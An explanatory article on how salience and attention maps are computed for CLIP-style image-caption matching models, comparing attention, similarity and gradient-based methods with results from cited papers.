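# Attention and salience maps for image-caption matching in contrastive vision-language models

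## What happens when a model matches a caption to an image?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and outputs a single number for how well they match. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them, and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The name now also covers later models with the same basic design. People use these models to search picture collections with a typed phrase, or to sort images into categories without training a new classifier.

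The score alone doesn't show which parts of the image or caption produced it. A photograph of a dog leaping for a frisbee may score well with the caption "a dog is playing with a frisbee" because of the dog, the frisbee, the lawn behind them or some combination. A salience map is a heat map that estimates how important each region of the image is to the score, and some methods make a similar map over the words of the caption. How far to trust such a map depends on what the model computes, so it helps to trace this example through that computation.

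### From the image to one vector

In many CLIP models, the image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² patches. The CLIP model ViT-B/16 cuts images of 224 by 224 pixels into 16-pixel squares, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. In a photo of a dog and a frisbee, the dog might fill forty of these patches and the frisbee five.

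Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a token, a vector that represents one piece of the input and that the network updates layer by layer. The encoder processes the 196 patch tokens together with one more, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every photograph. The final value of the class token represents the whole image.

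These 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector, so the vector accumulates the output of every layer.

Attention works as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers with a sum of one. Those numbers are the attention weights. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

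$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

If the class token has an attention weight of 0.3 on a frisbee patch, it takes in 0.3 times that patch's value vector. A patch with a large weight can still have little influence on the class token, for example when its value vector is close to zero.

ViT-B/16 runs this operation 12 times in parallel in each of its 12 layers. Each parallel copy, called an attention head, has its own matrices. One photograph therefore produces 144 tables of attention weights, each 197 by 197, and anyone who wants a single attention map has to choose among them or combine them. A common choice is the class token's row in the last layer, since it has one weight for every patch.

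After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token's vector. A final linear map, called the projection, turns its 768 numbers into 512, which form the image vector. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a method for making salience maps, points out that the last layer's outputs for the 196 patches therefore play no part in the matching score. The patches affect the score only through the information the class token took from them in the attention steps. By the later layers, the patch tokens have also exchanged information with one another, so the token at the frisbee's position may carry a good deal of information about the dog.

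### From the caption to a score

The text encoder is also a transformer. Radford and colleagues' version converts the caption to lower case, splits it into words and word pieces from a vocabulary of 49,152, and adds a marker at each end. In the base size it has 12 layers with 8 heads each. Attention runs in one direction, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "a dog is playing with a frisbee", the token for "dog" cannot draw on "frisbee". The end-of-text token comes last and can draw on the whole caption, so the encoder uses its final vector to represent the caption. Another linear projection turns that vector into a text vector of 512 numbers, in the same space as the image vector.

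The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With F_I for the image vector and F_T for the text vector,

$$S=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Once both are scaled to length one, the score is the sum of 512 products, each multiplying a number in the image vector by the number in the same position in the text vector. There is no reason to expect any single product to correspond to the dog or the frisbee.

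In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) write the model as s = g(a)·h(b), where g is the image encoder, a the image, h the text encoder and b the caption. A model of this form is called a dual encoder. Neither encoder receives the other's input, and their outputs are combined only in the final dot product. Large searches therefore need little computation, because a search engine can compute the vectors for a million photographs once and store them.

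The image encoder does not receive the caption as input, so it produces the same attention weights for a photograph whatever the caption says. A map of those weights alone cannot show how the model matched a particular caption. Zhao and colleagues therefore class raw attention as text-agnostic, along with rollout, a method that combines the attention of all layers. A caption-specific map has to use the text vector, for instance by working backwards from the score. Some other vision-language models have layers in which image and text tokens exchange information, and the attention weights in those layers can change with the caption.

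### What the training rewards

CLIP learns from batches of image-caption pairs. A batch of N pairs gives N² possible pairings, of which N are real and the other N² − N are not. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as follows, with x for image vectors and y for text vectors, all of length one:

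$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

For each image, the left-hand fraction compares the score of its true caption with the scores of all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction does the same for each caption, using all N images. The loss is therefore symmetric, and it is low when every true pair scores higher than any mismatched pair that shares its image or caption.

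The factor t controls how strongly a difference in score affects the probabilities. Its inverse is the temperature, which CLIP learns along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues initialized the temperature at 0.07, which makes t about 14, and capped t at 100. If the right caption scores 0.30 and a rival scores 0.25, the right caption gets about twice the rival's probability when t is 14, and about 150 times as much when t is 100. Small gaps in cosine can therefore decide a match. The absolute level of the scores matters much less, because adding the same amount to every score in the batch would leave this loss unchanged. However, a salience map for one caption usually explains why that caption scored as high as it did, rather than why it beat the next one by a given margin.

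The formula doesn't refer to regions of the image or to which of the caption's nouns matters most, so anything that separates the true pair from the others in the batch will lower the loss. In a batch with thirty dogs and one frisbee, the frisbee would be the better clue. The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one that describes another dog with a frisbee. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "usually noisy and imperfect".

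Their own alternative, SigLIP, treats each of the N² pairings as a separate yes-or-no question, so it does not need to compare a pair with the rest of the batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps that loss and adds training objectives that improve localisation. After the last layer, an extra attention step combines the patch outputs (256 of them for an image of 256 by 256 pixels) into one vector, which represents the image in place of a class token. The final patch outputs therefore contribute to the matching score, so the point about unused outputs applies only to class-token models. Map-making methods that rely on the class token need changes to work on a model like SigLIP 2.

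### Three questions for one map

For the dog photograph, a salience map from ViT-B/16 typically starts as a 14-by-14 grid of 196 numbers, which software stretches to the size of the image and colours. Many such maps are attributions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) defines attribution as quantifying how specific variables, such as input tokens, influence a model's behaviour. Readers often want something else from heat maps, though, and can take the same red patch as an answer to any of three largely unrelated questions: where the encoder attends, what the score depends on, and where the named object is.

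Attention weights show where the encoder attends. They can be read directly, without a caption, though in CLIP they tend to be very sparse.

Finding out whether the score depends on the frisbee means removing the frisbee, or altering something else, and seeing whether the score falls, or at least estimating the effect of such a change. *Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (2025), which fine-tunes CLIP to predict properties such as how memorable an image is, tests whether a prediction depends on an attention head's pattern. It replaces the class token's weights in that head with equal weights on every patch, runs the image again and compares the two predictions. If the prediction barely changes, the head's original pattern made little difference to it, however striking the pattern looks. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) similarly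 advises interpreting attention-based maps cautiously because saliency methods are non-causal.

The location of the named object depends only on the photograph, so a person can mark it without a model by drawing a box around the dog. If CLIP's score for the caption rests mostly on the frisbee, a good map of what the score depends on will highlight the frisbee rather than the dog, and a map that neatly outlines the dog will be misleading about the model. Zhao and colleagues test faithfulness and localisation separately. To test faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the output depends on, they delete and insert pixels in the order the map ranks them. To test localisation, they compare the map with objects that people have marked. Some captions have no object to mark. Their map for "standing", for example, highlighted a person's legs and also some sticks upright in the snow.

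### The subject and the other objects

The subject of a caption is the thing it is mainly about, here the dog. Every other object in the image is a non-subject object, whether the caption names it, like the frisbee, or leaves it out, as it would a park bench in the background. Some captions, such as "a dog and a cat on a sofa", have no single subject, but the distinction is clear enough to use for most captions.

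A model isn't necessarily wrong to give weight to an object that the caption names but that isn't its subject. The caption mentions a frisbee, so a picture of the same dog without one ought to score lower. The balance between the two may be surprising, though. In Zhao and colleagues' maps for a picture paired with the sentence about the dog and the frisbee, CLIP gave more importance to the frisbee, while BLIP, another vision-language model, gave more to the dog. This is only one picture, so it doesn't show how often either model behaves this way.

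Weight on an object the caption doesn't name is harder to defend, though it can also be reasonable, since water is evidence for a boat. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows an image of a cat and a dog in which the map for "cat" also covered the dog. In images dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, the map for "person" barely highlighted the person. The paper attributes this partly to the separate encoders and to web captions, which together favour an image vector centred on the most prominent object and its surroundings. That fits the architecture, since the image encoder has to compress the whole scene before the caption is considered. However, the evidence is a handful of heat maps, and the spread onto the dog could also be a defect of the map.

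### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a lighter form, low-rank adaptation, that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the pretrained model has a weight matrix W₀ of size d by k, the adapted model uses

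$$W=W_0+BA$$

with B of size d by r and A of size r by k. The rank r is a small number. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 2, training adjusts 3,072 numbers in place of 589,824. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original, and so are its maps.

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, applied LoRA at rank 2 to the query, key and value matrices in every layer of both CLIP encoders. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, so this training can directly change where the image encoder attends. Basic prompt tuning, by contrast, trains only a few input vectors for the text encoder. It doesn't change the image encoder's attention, so a caption-specific map can change only through the text vector.

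The training task may also change. Zanella and Ben Ayed trained on a few labelled images per category, with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the category name, so the incorrect captions for each image came from a fixed list of other categories rather than from a batch of assorted web captions. A feature that helped distinguish web captions may be useless for distinguishing cat breeds, and vice versa. After training, researchers can add the product BA to W₀, which gives a model of the same shape as the original. They can then run the same map-making method on both models and compare the two maps of the dog photograph patch by patch.

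## Do attention weights and patch similarities show what was matched?

The two simplest kinds of salience map reuse numbers that the image encoder already computes. An attention map shows the class token's attention weight on each patch. A patch-text similarity map compares each patch's vector with the caption's vector. Both need only one pass through the model but are easy to misread.

### Attention maps and rollout

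Researchers usually make a raw attention map by averaging the class token's last-layer attention weights over the heads. The map leaves out the earlier layers, where tokens exchange information. In a photo of a dog and a frisbee, the token at the dog's ear may carry information from the frisbee, but the map shows all of that token's weight at the ear.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace information back to the patch it came from. It averages each layer's heads into a single matrix A, 197 by 197, and adds the identity matrix I, because every token keeps its existing vector when an attention step adds something to it. Halving the result makes each row sum to one again. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all 12 layers:

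$$R=\tilde A_{12}\,\tilde A_{11}\cdots\tilde A_{1},\qquad \tilde A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I)$$

The class token's row of R is the map. With only two layers, the product would be

$$R=\tfrac14\,(A_2A_1+A_2+A_1+I)$$

The term A₂A₁ covers information that moved in both layers. Suppose a dog patch attends to a frisbee patch with weight 0.4 in layer 1, and the class token attends to that dog patch with weight 0.5 in layer 2. This route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the frisbee patch's entry in A₂A₁. The terms A₂ and A₁ cover information that moved in only one layer.

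Neither calculation uses the caption, so the dog photograph gets the same raw map and the same rollout map for "a dog is playing with a frisbee" as for "a red car". This is easy to overlook when the caption names the picture's one prominent object, because the map then looks right.

### A large weight can contribute little

Attention maps also leave out the value vectors. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, write the output of CLIP's attention pooling as a sum over patches, in which each patch's attention weight multiplies its projected value. Call the weight aᵢ, the projected value uᵢ and the text vector t. The dot product of the pooled output with the text vector then splits into one term per patch:

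$$t\cdot\sum_i a_i u_i=\sum_i a_i\,(t\cdot u_i)$$

If two patches have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their projected values align with the text by 0.01 and 0.5, the first contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the score and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An attention map would show the first patch nine times as strongly, although the second supplies about 85% of the total. A patch with a large weight would lower the score if its alignment were negative. A different caption would change the alignments but not the weights, which could reverse which patch contributes more.

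The sum is exact only for a single pooling step. In a vision transformer, the class token also contains information from earlier layers, and a feed-forward network processes it after each attention step. These are further reasons not to read an attention weight as a contribution.

Researchers had already debated this question for language models. Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and still get the same prediction, so they doubted that the weights explained it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the rest of the model along with the weights. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) uses attention maps to describe how the encoder changes during training,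 but not to explain its predictions. That caution seems right for CLIP, because the attention weight is only one of two factors that determine each patch's contribution.

### Bright spots on empty background

In many vision transformers, some of the class token's largest attention weights fall on patches of plain sky or wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) traced these weights to tokens whose vectors have about ten times the usual norm, or length. Most of their measurements come from DINOv2, an image model that learns without captions, but they also found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. In DINOv2, about 2% of tokens had these high norms, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

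Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single tokens to see what information each kind held. The classifiers identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token and 41.7% of the time from an ordinary one. They identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token, but only 17.1% of the time from an ordinary one. The encoder apparently reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on the sky may therefore mark a place where the class token picked up information about the plane.

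*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that the position of these high-norm tokens has little to do with the picture. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high norms appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons seemed to cause them. By editing such neurons' activations, the researchers could move the high norms to any patch they chose, or into an extra token outside the image. Moving them out of OpenCLIP's image raised the overlap between its attention maps and the marked objects from 34.7% to 40.0%, and classification accuracy stayed the same. Deleting the activations instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model relies on having these tokens somewhere, but not at a particular patch.

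A high-norm token erases the image content at its position. Writing a misleading word on an object often makes CLIP misclassify it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%.

The global information may come from the class token itself. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) tracks the affected patches through DINOv2. These patches first put unusually large attention weights on the class token, then grew in norm, and only later received large weights from it. Blocking patches from attending to the class token reduced the average norm of the affected patches by 76% and the class token's attention to them by about 60%. This intervention is better evidence than the order of events. The paper also reports broadly similar trends in OpenCLIP.

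*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) proposes instead that high-norm tokens mainly carry texture and background structure. Part of its evidence comes from a vision-language model's descriptions of the patches where features of these tokens were most active. But high-norm tokens tend to occur in the background, so the descriptions would probably mention background whatever the tokens stored. Darcet and colleagues used classifiers to test the tokens' contents more directly.

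### Comparing each patch with the caption

A patch-text similarity map does depend on the caption. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, call their version the Image-Text Similarity Map, or ITSM. They take the last layer's output for each patch, apply the projection that CLIP normally applies to the class token, and compute the cosine with the text vector. If pᵢ is the projected vector of patch i, the map is

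$$M_i=\frac{p_i\cdot F_T}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

They then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues found that the background usually scored higher than the object, although one would expect the dog's patches to score highest for "a photo of a dog".

To measure this, they subtracted the map's average value on the background from its average value on the object. On Pascal VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with marked objects, the difference was −18.6 percentage points for CLIP ViT-B/16 and −27.1 for a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. A follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found a negative difference for all five CLIP models it tested, on all four datasets. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) likewise reports that words describing an object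 have low similarity with the patches that contain it.

The inversion also appears in patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, which influence CLIP's score, unlike the last layer's patch outputs, which the score never uses. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that in CLIP ViT-B/16 the object's patches from this earlier layer had a higher average score than the background's in only 2.0% of images. The figure was below 23% for every contrastive model they tested and above 90% for most ordinary vision-transformer classifiers.

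The inverted maps still contain information about location. Li and colleagues' simplest remedy in 2022 was to swap high and low values, which raised the overlap with the marked objects on Pascal VOC from 17.5% to 36.3% for ViT-B/16. The improvement doesn't explain why the maps were inverted.

### Possible reasons for the inversion

Li and colleagues (2022) attribute the inverted similarity map to pooling, the step that combines the patches into one image vector. When they started the image encoder from the weights of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the attention maps became much better, but the similarity map remained inverted. They then froze CLIP and trained new final projections with three kinds of pooling. The difference between object and background was −13.9 points with attention pooling, −4.1 with plain averaging and +16.7 with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each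 feature across the patches. They concluded that average-like pooling lets features shift from objects to the background.

The experiment shows that pooling can affect the map. However, the projections trained with max pooling are new parts, so their behaviour may not explain why the original CLIP's maps are inverted. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because most ordinary classifiers in Schaffer and colleagues' study also gather patch information through attention, and their maps aren't inverted. The softmax in CLIP's training loss can't be the whole explanation either. Schaffer and colleagues trained a class-token version of SigLIP, which doesn't use that softmax, and its maps were also mostly inverted.

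The follow-up paper by Li and colleagues separates the inversion from another fault, stray bright spots that appear for almost any caption. It attributes the spots to redundant features, which don't distinguish one category from another. When the researchers gave CLIP an empty string instead of a caption, the map had much the same spots as the maps for real labels. This is good evidence that part of each map doesn't depend on the caption. The paper attributes the inversion to the attention step, which links patches showing different things. In a test on the Pascal Context dataset, changes to the architecture, mainly to attention, moved the difference from −16.7 to +31.2 points, and removing the redundant features added only another 3.2 points.

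High-norm background tokens are a third possible explanation for the inversion. A caption describes the whole image, so a background token that stores information about the whole image could match it well. But such tokens were only about 2% of the total in DINOv2, and so few could hardly raise the average similarity of an entire background that much. Their high norm doesn't raise the similarity itself, because cosine similarity divides it out. ResNet versions of CLIP also have inverted maps, but *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) found no comparable outliers among the tokens that enter the pooling layer. High-norm tokens probably account for some isolated bright patches rather than for the general inversion.

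Schaffer and colleagues question whether there is a fault to explain. They prove that a small transformer can solve a simple classification task perfectly with infinitely many sets of weights, some of which give ordinary maps and some inverted ones. For example, suppose a dog patch holds the vector −t, the exact opposite of the text vector for "dog", and the matrix that produces its value vector multiplies everything by −1. The class token then receives t, so the patch raises the score for "dog", even though comparing the patch directly with the text would give the lowest possible similarity. A real CLIP model is much more complicated, but it too transforms a patch's vector before the class token receives it, so the untransformed vector need not match the caption.

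### Changing the last layers to get cleaner maps

MaskCLIP, a method by Zhou and colleagues, instead compares the text vector with each patch's transformed vector. The image runs through the encoder normally up to the last attention step, where MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys, so patches no longer exchange information there. Each patch's value vector then goes through the remaining projections separately, using the weights CLIP learned. In the example with the reversed dog patch, this comparison would restore the right sign.

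The other method, CLIP Surgery, comes from Li and colleagues' 2023 paper and makes three changes. It first replaces the usual comparison of queries with keys by a comparison of values with values, where s is a scaling factor:

$$\text{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Each patch now takes most from patches whose values resemble its own, so dog patches mainly draw on other dog patches.

Changing several layers in this way disrupts the layers after them, and in Li and colleagues' test the map stayed inverted, at −7.7 points. CLIP Surgery therefore adds a second path from about the middle of the encoder. The original path is unaltered and supplies the input to each layer. The second path adds up the outputs of the altered attention steps and leaves out the feed-forward networks. To justify this omission, Li and colleagues compared each component's output with the correct labels. The last feed-forward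 network's output had a cosine of only 0.12 with them, lower than CLIP's usual cosine for wrong labels.

The last change removes the redundant features. With a list of categories, CLIP Surgery estimates what their maps have in common and subtracts it. With a single caption, it subtracts the match with an empty string, which amounts to

$$S_i=p_i\cdot(F_T-F_{\text{empty}})$$

where pᵢ is now the patch's vector from the second path.

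Much of the improvement seems to come from the choice of vectors to compare. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the attention step in ViT-B/16 and used the patches to divide Pascal VOC images into labelled regions. Average overlap with the correct regions was 13.4% with CLIP's own attention and 45.3% with value-value attention. The paper also tested a substitute for softmax that sets small weights to exactly zero, on the theory that many tiny weights on irrelevant patches add up to noise. The substitute raised overlap from 13.4% to 23.3% with CLIP's own attention but lowered it from 45.3% to 42.5% with value-value attention. The tiny weights therefore explain part of the problem with CLIP's own attention, but value-value attention had little of this noise to remove.

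These results concern localisation, and a map can highlight the dog without showing what produced the score. Zhao and colleagues object that similarity-map methods only run forwards through the model, so the features they highlight may not have contributed to the final prediction. MaskCLIP, for instance, would show the alignments of the two patches in the earlier example, 0.01 and 0.5, and ignore their weights. If the second patch's weight were 0 instead of 0.1, that patch would contribute nothing in this step, but MaskCLIP would show it just as brightly.

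The objection applies even more strongly to CLIP Surgery, because CLIP's score never passes through the second path and depends on the feed-forward networks that this path omits. Li and colleagues reply that their method explains the original CLIP because it reuses the original weights and needs no training, unlike methods that add newly trained projections. Reusing the weights shows that CLIP's features contain information about where the dog is, but not that the matching score used this information. In one of their own tests, the altered calculation gave different answers from CLIP's, and subtracting the redundant features raised average precision for recognizing several objects per image from 47.1% to 52.6%.

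### Letting the image encoder see the caption

Attention can depend on the caption if the image encoder receives the caption as an input. *ELIP* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for image search. CLIP's text encoder turns the query into a vector, and a small trained network converts this vector into ten extra tokens. These tokens enter the first layer of the image encoder together with the patches and the class token. The patches and the class token can attend to them, so a different query can change the attention weights in every layer. CLIP's own weights remain frozen.

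Because ELIP's image vector depends on the query, a search engine cannot compute it in advance. Zhan and colleagues therefore use ordinary CLIP to rank the whole collection and run ELIP only on the top candidates. In their tests on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, they ran ELIP on the top 100. The correct image came first for 45.6% of queries, up from 40.2% with CLIP alone.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the class token's attention maps in CLIP and ELIP. For "A young woman holding a giant tennis racket", ELIP put more attention than CLIP on the woman and the racket. When the caption didn't match the picture, the two models' maps hardly differed. Zhan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the text helps the encoder select relevant features. But they compared only a few example images. The class token can also take information about the query directly from the ten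 extra tokens, which a map of the patches alone would not show.

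## How do gradients turn the matching score into a map?

A gradient-based map is computed from gradients of the matching score. The gradient with respect to a number inside the encoder is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. If raising one feature of a frisbee patch by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, the gradient for that feature is 0.2. Software can compute these gradients for the whole encoder in a single backward pass. The score depends on the text vector, so a different caption gives different gradients, even though the attention weights stay the same.

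A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a patch's attention weight, which differs from how much the patch contributes to the score. In the earlier example of a single pooling step, two patches had attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and alignments with the text of 0.01 and 0.5. The gradient for each patch equals its alignment, and multiplying it by the attention weight gives the patch's contribution, which is 0.009 and 0.05, respectively. If the better-aligned patch had a weight of zero, its gradient would still be 0.5, but it would contribute nothing to the score.

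Gradients also describe only small changes. For a set of features A and a small change ΔA,

$$S(A+\Delta A)\approx S(A)+\sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_j}\,\Delta A_j$$

Taking the frisbee out of the picture is a large change, and this approximation may predict its effect badly.

### Grad-CAM and the unused patch outputs

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks. A layer of such a network has many channels, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM gives every channel a single weight, the average gradient over its grid, and adds up the weighted channels. With z for the value of channel c at position i, and n positions,

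$$w_c=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_{ic}},\qquad M_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,z_{ic}\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only positions that appear to raise the score.

In a vision transformer, each patch token can serve as a position and its 768 numbers as the channels. The last layer won't work because the matching score doesn't use the patches' final outputs, so their gradients are all zero and the map is blank. Zhao and colleagues therefore go back one layer, and so do Chen, Li and colleagues in *gScoreCAM*. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) got their best Grad-CAM results on ViT-B/16 from layer 8 of the 12.

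Even from a usable layer, the maps are poor. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often highlighted the object but also many unrelated points. A likely cause is that Grad-CAM averages the gradients into a single weight per channel. This suits a network that ends by averaging over its grid, because every position then affects the output equally. CLIP gathers information through attention, so the same feature can matter a great deal on one patch and hardly at all on another.

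Chen and colleagues examined Grad-CAM's channel weights in RN50x16, a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder. About 47% of the weights were negative, and the average map over 4,000 samples was negative everywhere before the ReLU. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, it probably discards much of what Grad-CAM computes for this model.

### Using gradients to choose channels

Chen and colleagues' own method, gScoreCAM, uses gradients only to select channels. The last convolutional layer of RN50x16 has 3,072 channels, each a 12-by-12 grid, and gScoreCAM keeps the 300 with the highest average gradient. It enlarges each of these to the size of the photograph and multiplies the two, which darkens every region where the channel is inactive. CLIP then scores the 300 masked photographs against the caption, and a softmax turns these scores into the weights for adding up the channels. A channel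 that is active on the frisbee gets a high weight if the frisbee alone matches the caption well.

An older method, ScoreCAM, does the same with all 3,072 channels. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it took about 56 seconds per image, while gScoreCAM took 7.4. To compare accuracy, the researchers drew a box around the largest highlighted area and checked whether it overlapped enough with a box a person had drawn around the object. On COCO, gScoreCAM succeeded 20.8% of the time, ScoreCAM 20.4% and Grad-CAM 11.6%.

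Most of this improvement over Grad-CAM seems to come from scoring the masked photographs rather than from the gradients. With 300 channels chosen at random, the success rate was still 18.6%. The improvement also depended on the type of encoder. On the vision transformer ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM's success rate was only 12.7%, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't generalize well to transformers.

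### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, went back to the attention weights and used gradients to correct them. Other papers call their method GAME, GAE, CheferCAM or HilaCAM. For each layer, GAME multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

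$$\bar A=\text{mean over heads of }\big(\nabla A\odot A\big)^{+}$$

Here ∇A is the table of gradients, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign stands for ReLU. A second table, R, tracks how much each token draws on each original patch. It starts as the identity matrix, since every token at first contains only its own content. Each layer then updates it:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

After the last layer, the class token's row of R is the map. The same calculation in the text encoder gives a map over the words, taken from the end-of-text token's row.

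The procedure resembles rollout, but rollout weights all heads equally and does not use the caption. Chefer and colleagues argue that a plain average distorts the result, citing earlier evidence that heads differ in importance. Including the gradient gives more weight to heads that the score is sensitive to. In the two-patch example, GAME would give the patches values of 0.009 and 0.05, while a raw attention map would give them 0.9 and 0.1.

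The calculation is less exact for a full encoder. Because GAME discards negative products before averaging, a patch that raises the score by 0.05 through one head and lowers it by 0.05 through another still gets a positive value. The products of several layers are also hard to interpret, because each layer's gradient already includes the effects of all later layers, and GAME then multiplies it by those layers' gradients as well.

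Most complaints about GAME concern sparse attention. Zhao and colleagues found its maps of CLIP confusing for this reason. Bousselham and colleagues saw the same bright background spots as in raw attention maps, and in their example for "basket", the basket hardly stood out from the noise. Some of these spots may accurately reflect the model, since the class token does pick up information there.

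### LeGrad: the gradient without the attention weight

Bousselham and colleagues' method, LeGrad, leaves the attention weights out and maps the gradients themselves. At each layer l, it averages the output tokens and compares the result with the text vector, which gives an intermediate score s_l. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights, removes negative values, and averages over heads, over all the tokens that attend to a patch, and over the layers:

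$$E_i=\frac1L\sum_{l}\frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial s_l}{\partial A^{l}_{ji}}\right)^{+}$$

L is the number of layers, h the number of heads and n the number of patches. The entry A_ji is token j's attention weight on patch i.

According to the supplement to the later version, *LeGrad* (2025), a positive gradient means more attention to the patch would strengthen the match. In the two-patch example, LeGrad would show 0.01 and 0.5, as MaskCLIP would. Zhao and colleagues' objection to similarity maps therefore also applies to LeGrad, since a patch can be bright even if the class token took almost nothing from it.

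CLIP never compares the tokens of an intermediate layer, such as layer 6, with a caption, so the gradient of LeGrad's score for that layer is not a gradient of the matching score. LeGrad's supplement reports a test of this design on OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which hides the regions a map ranks highest and measures the accuracy that remains. Lower accuracy means that the map was better at finding regions the model needed. The average remaining accuracy was 19.95% when LeGrad used only the last layer and 15.23% when it used all layers, which is reasonable evidence that the intermediate scores help.

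LeGrad largely removes the bright background spots, because the gradients for those patches are close to zero. This makes the maps easier to read, but they may leave out information that CLIP relies on.

On OpenImages V7, a collection with thousands of kinds of marked objects, LeGrad's overlap with the correct regions was 48.4% for ViT-B/16. The best competing method reached 9.4%, Grad-CAM 8.7% and GAME 5.9%. I suspect the gap is so wide partly because of how the test works.

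Bousselham and colleagues counted a region as highlighted only if its value was above half of the map's range, and a sparse map has few such regions. When they instead hid the highest-ranked regions, the differences were much smaller. The remaining accuracy averaged 14.0% for LeGrad, 14.3% for the best competing method and 17.7% for GAME.

SigLIP has no class token, so LeGrad instead applies the model's final pooling step to the tokens of every layer and takes gradients with respect to the pooling weights. Every method Bousselham and colleagues tried on SigLIP highlighted the same background regions regardless of the caption. They therefore made a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and blanked out every place where that map exceeded 0.8. CLIP Surgery similarly subtracts the match with an empty string.

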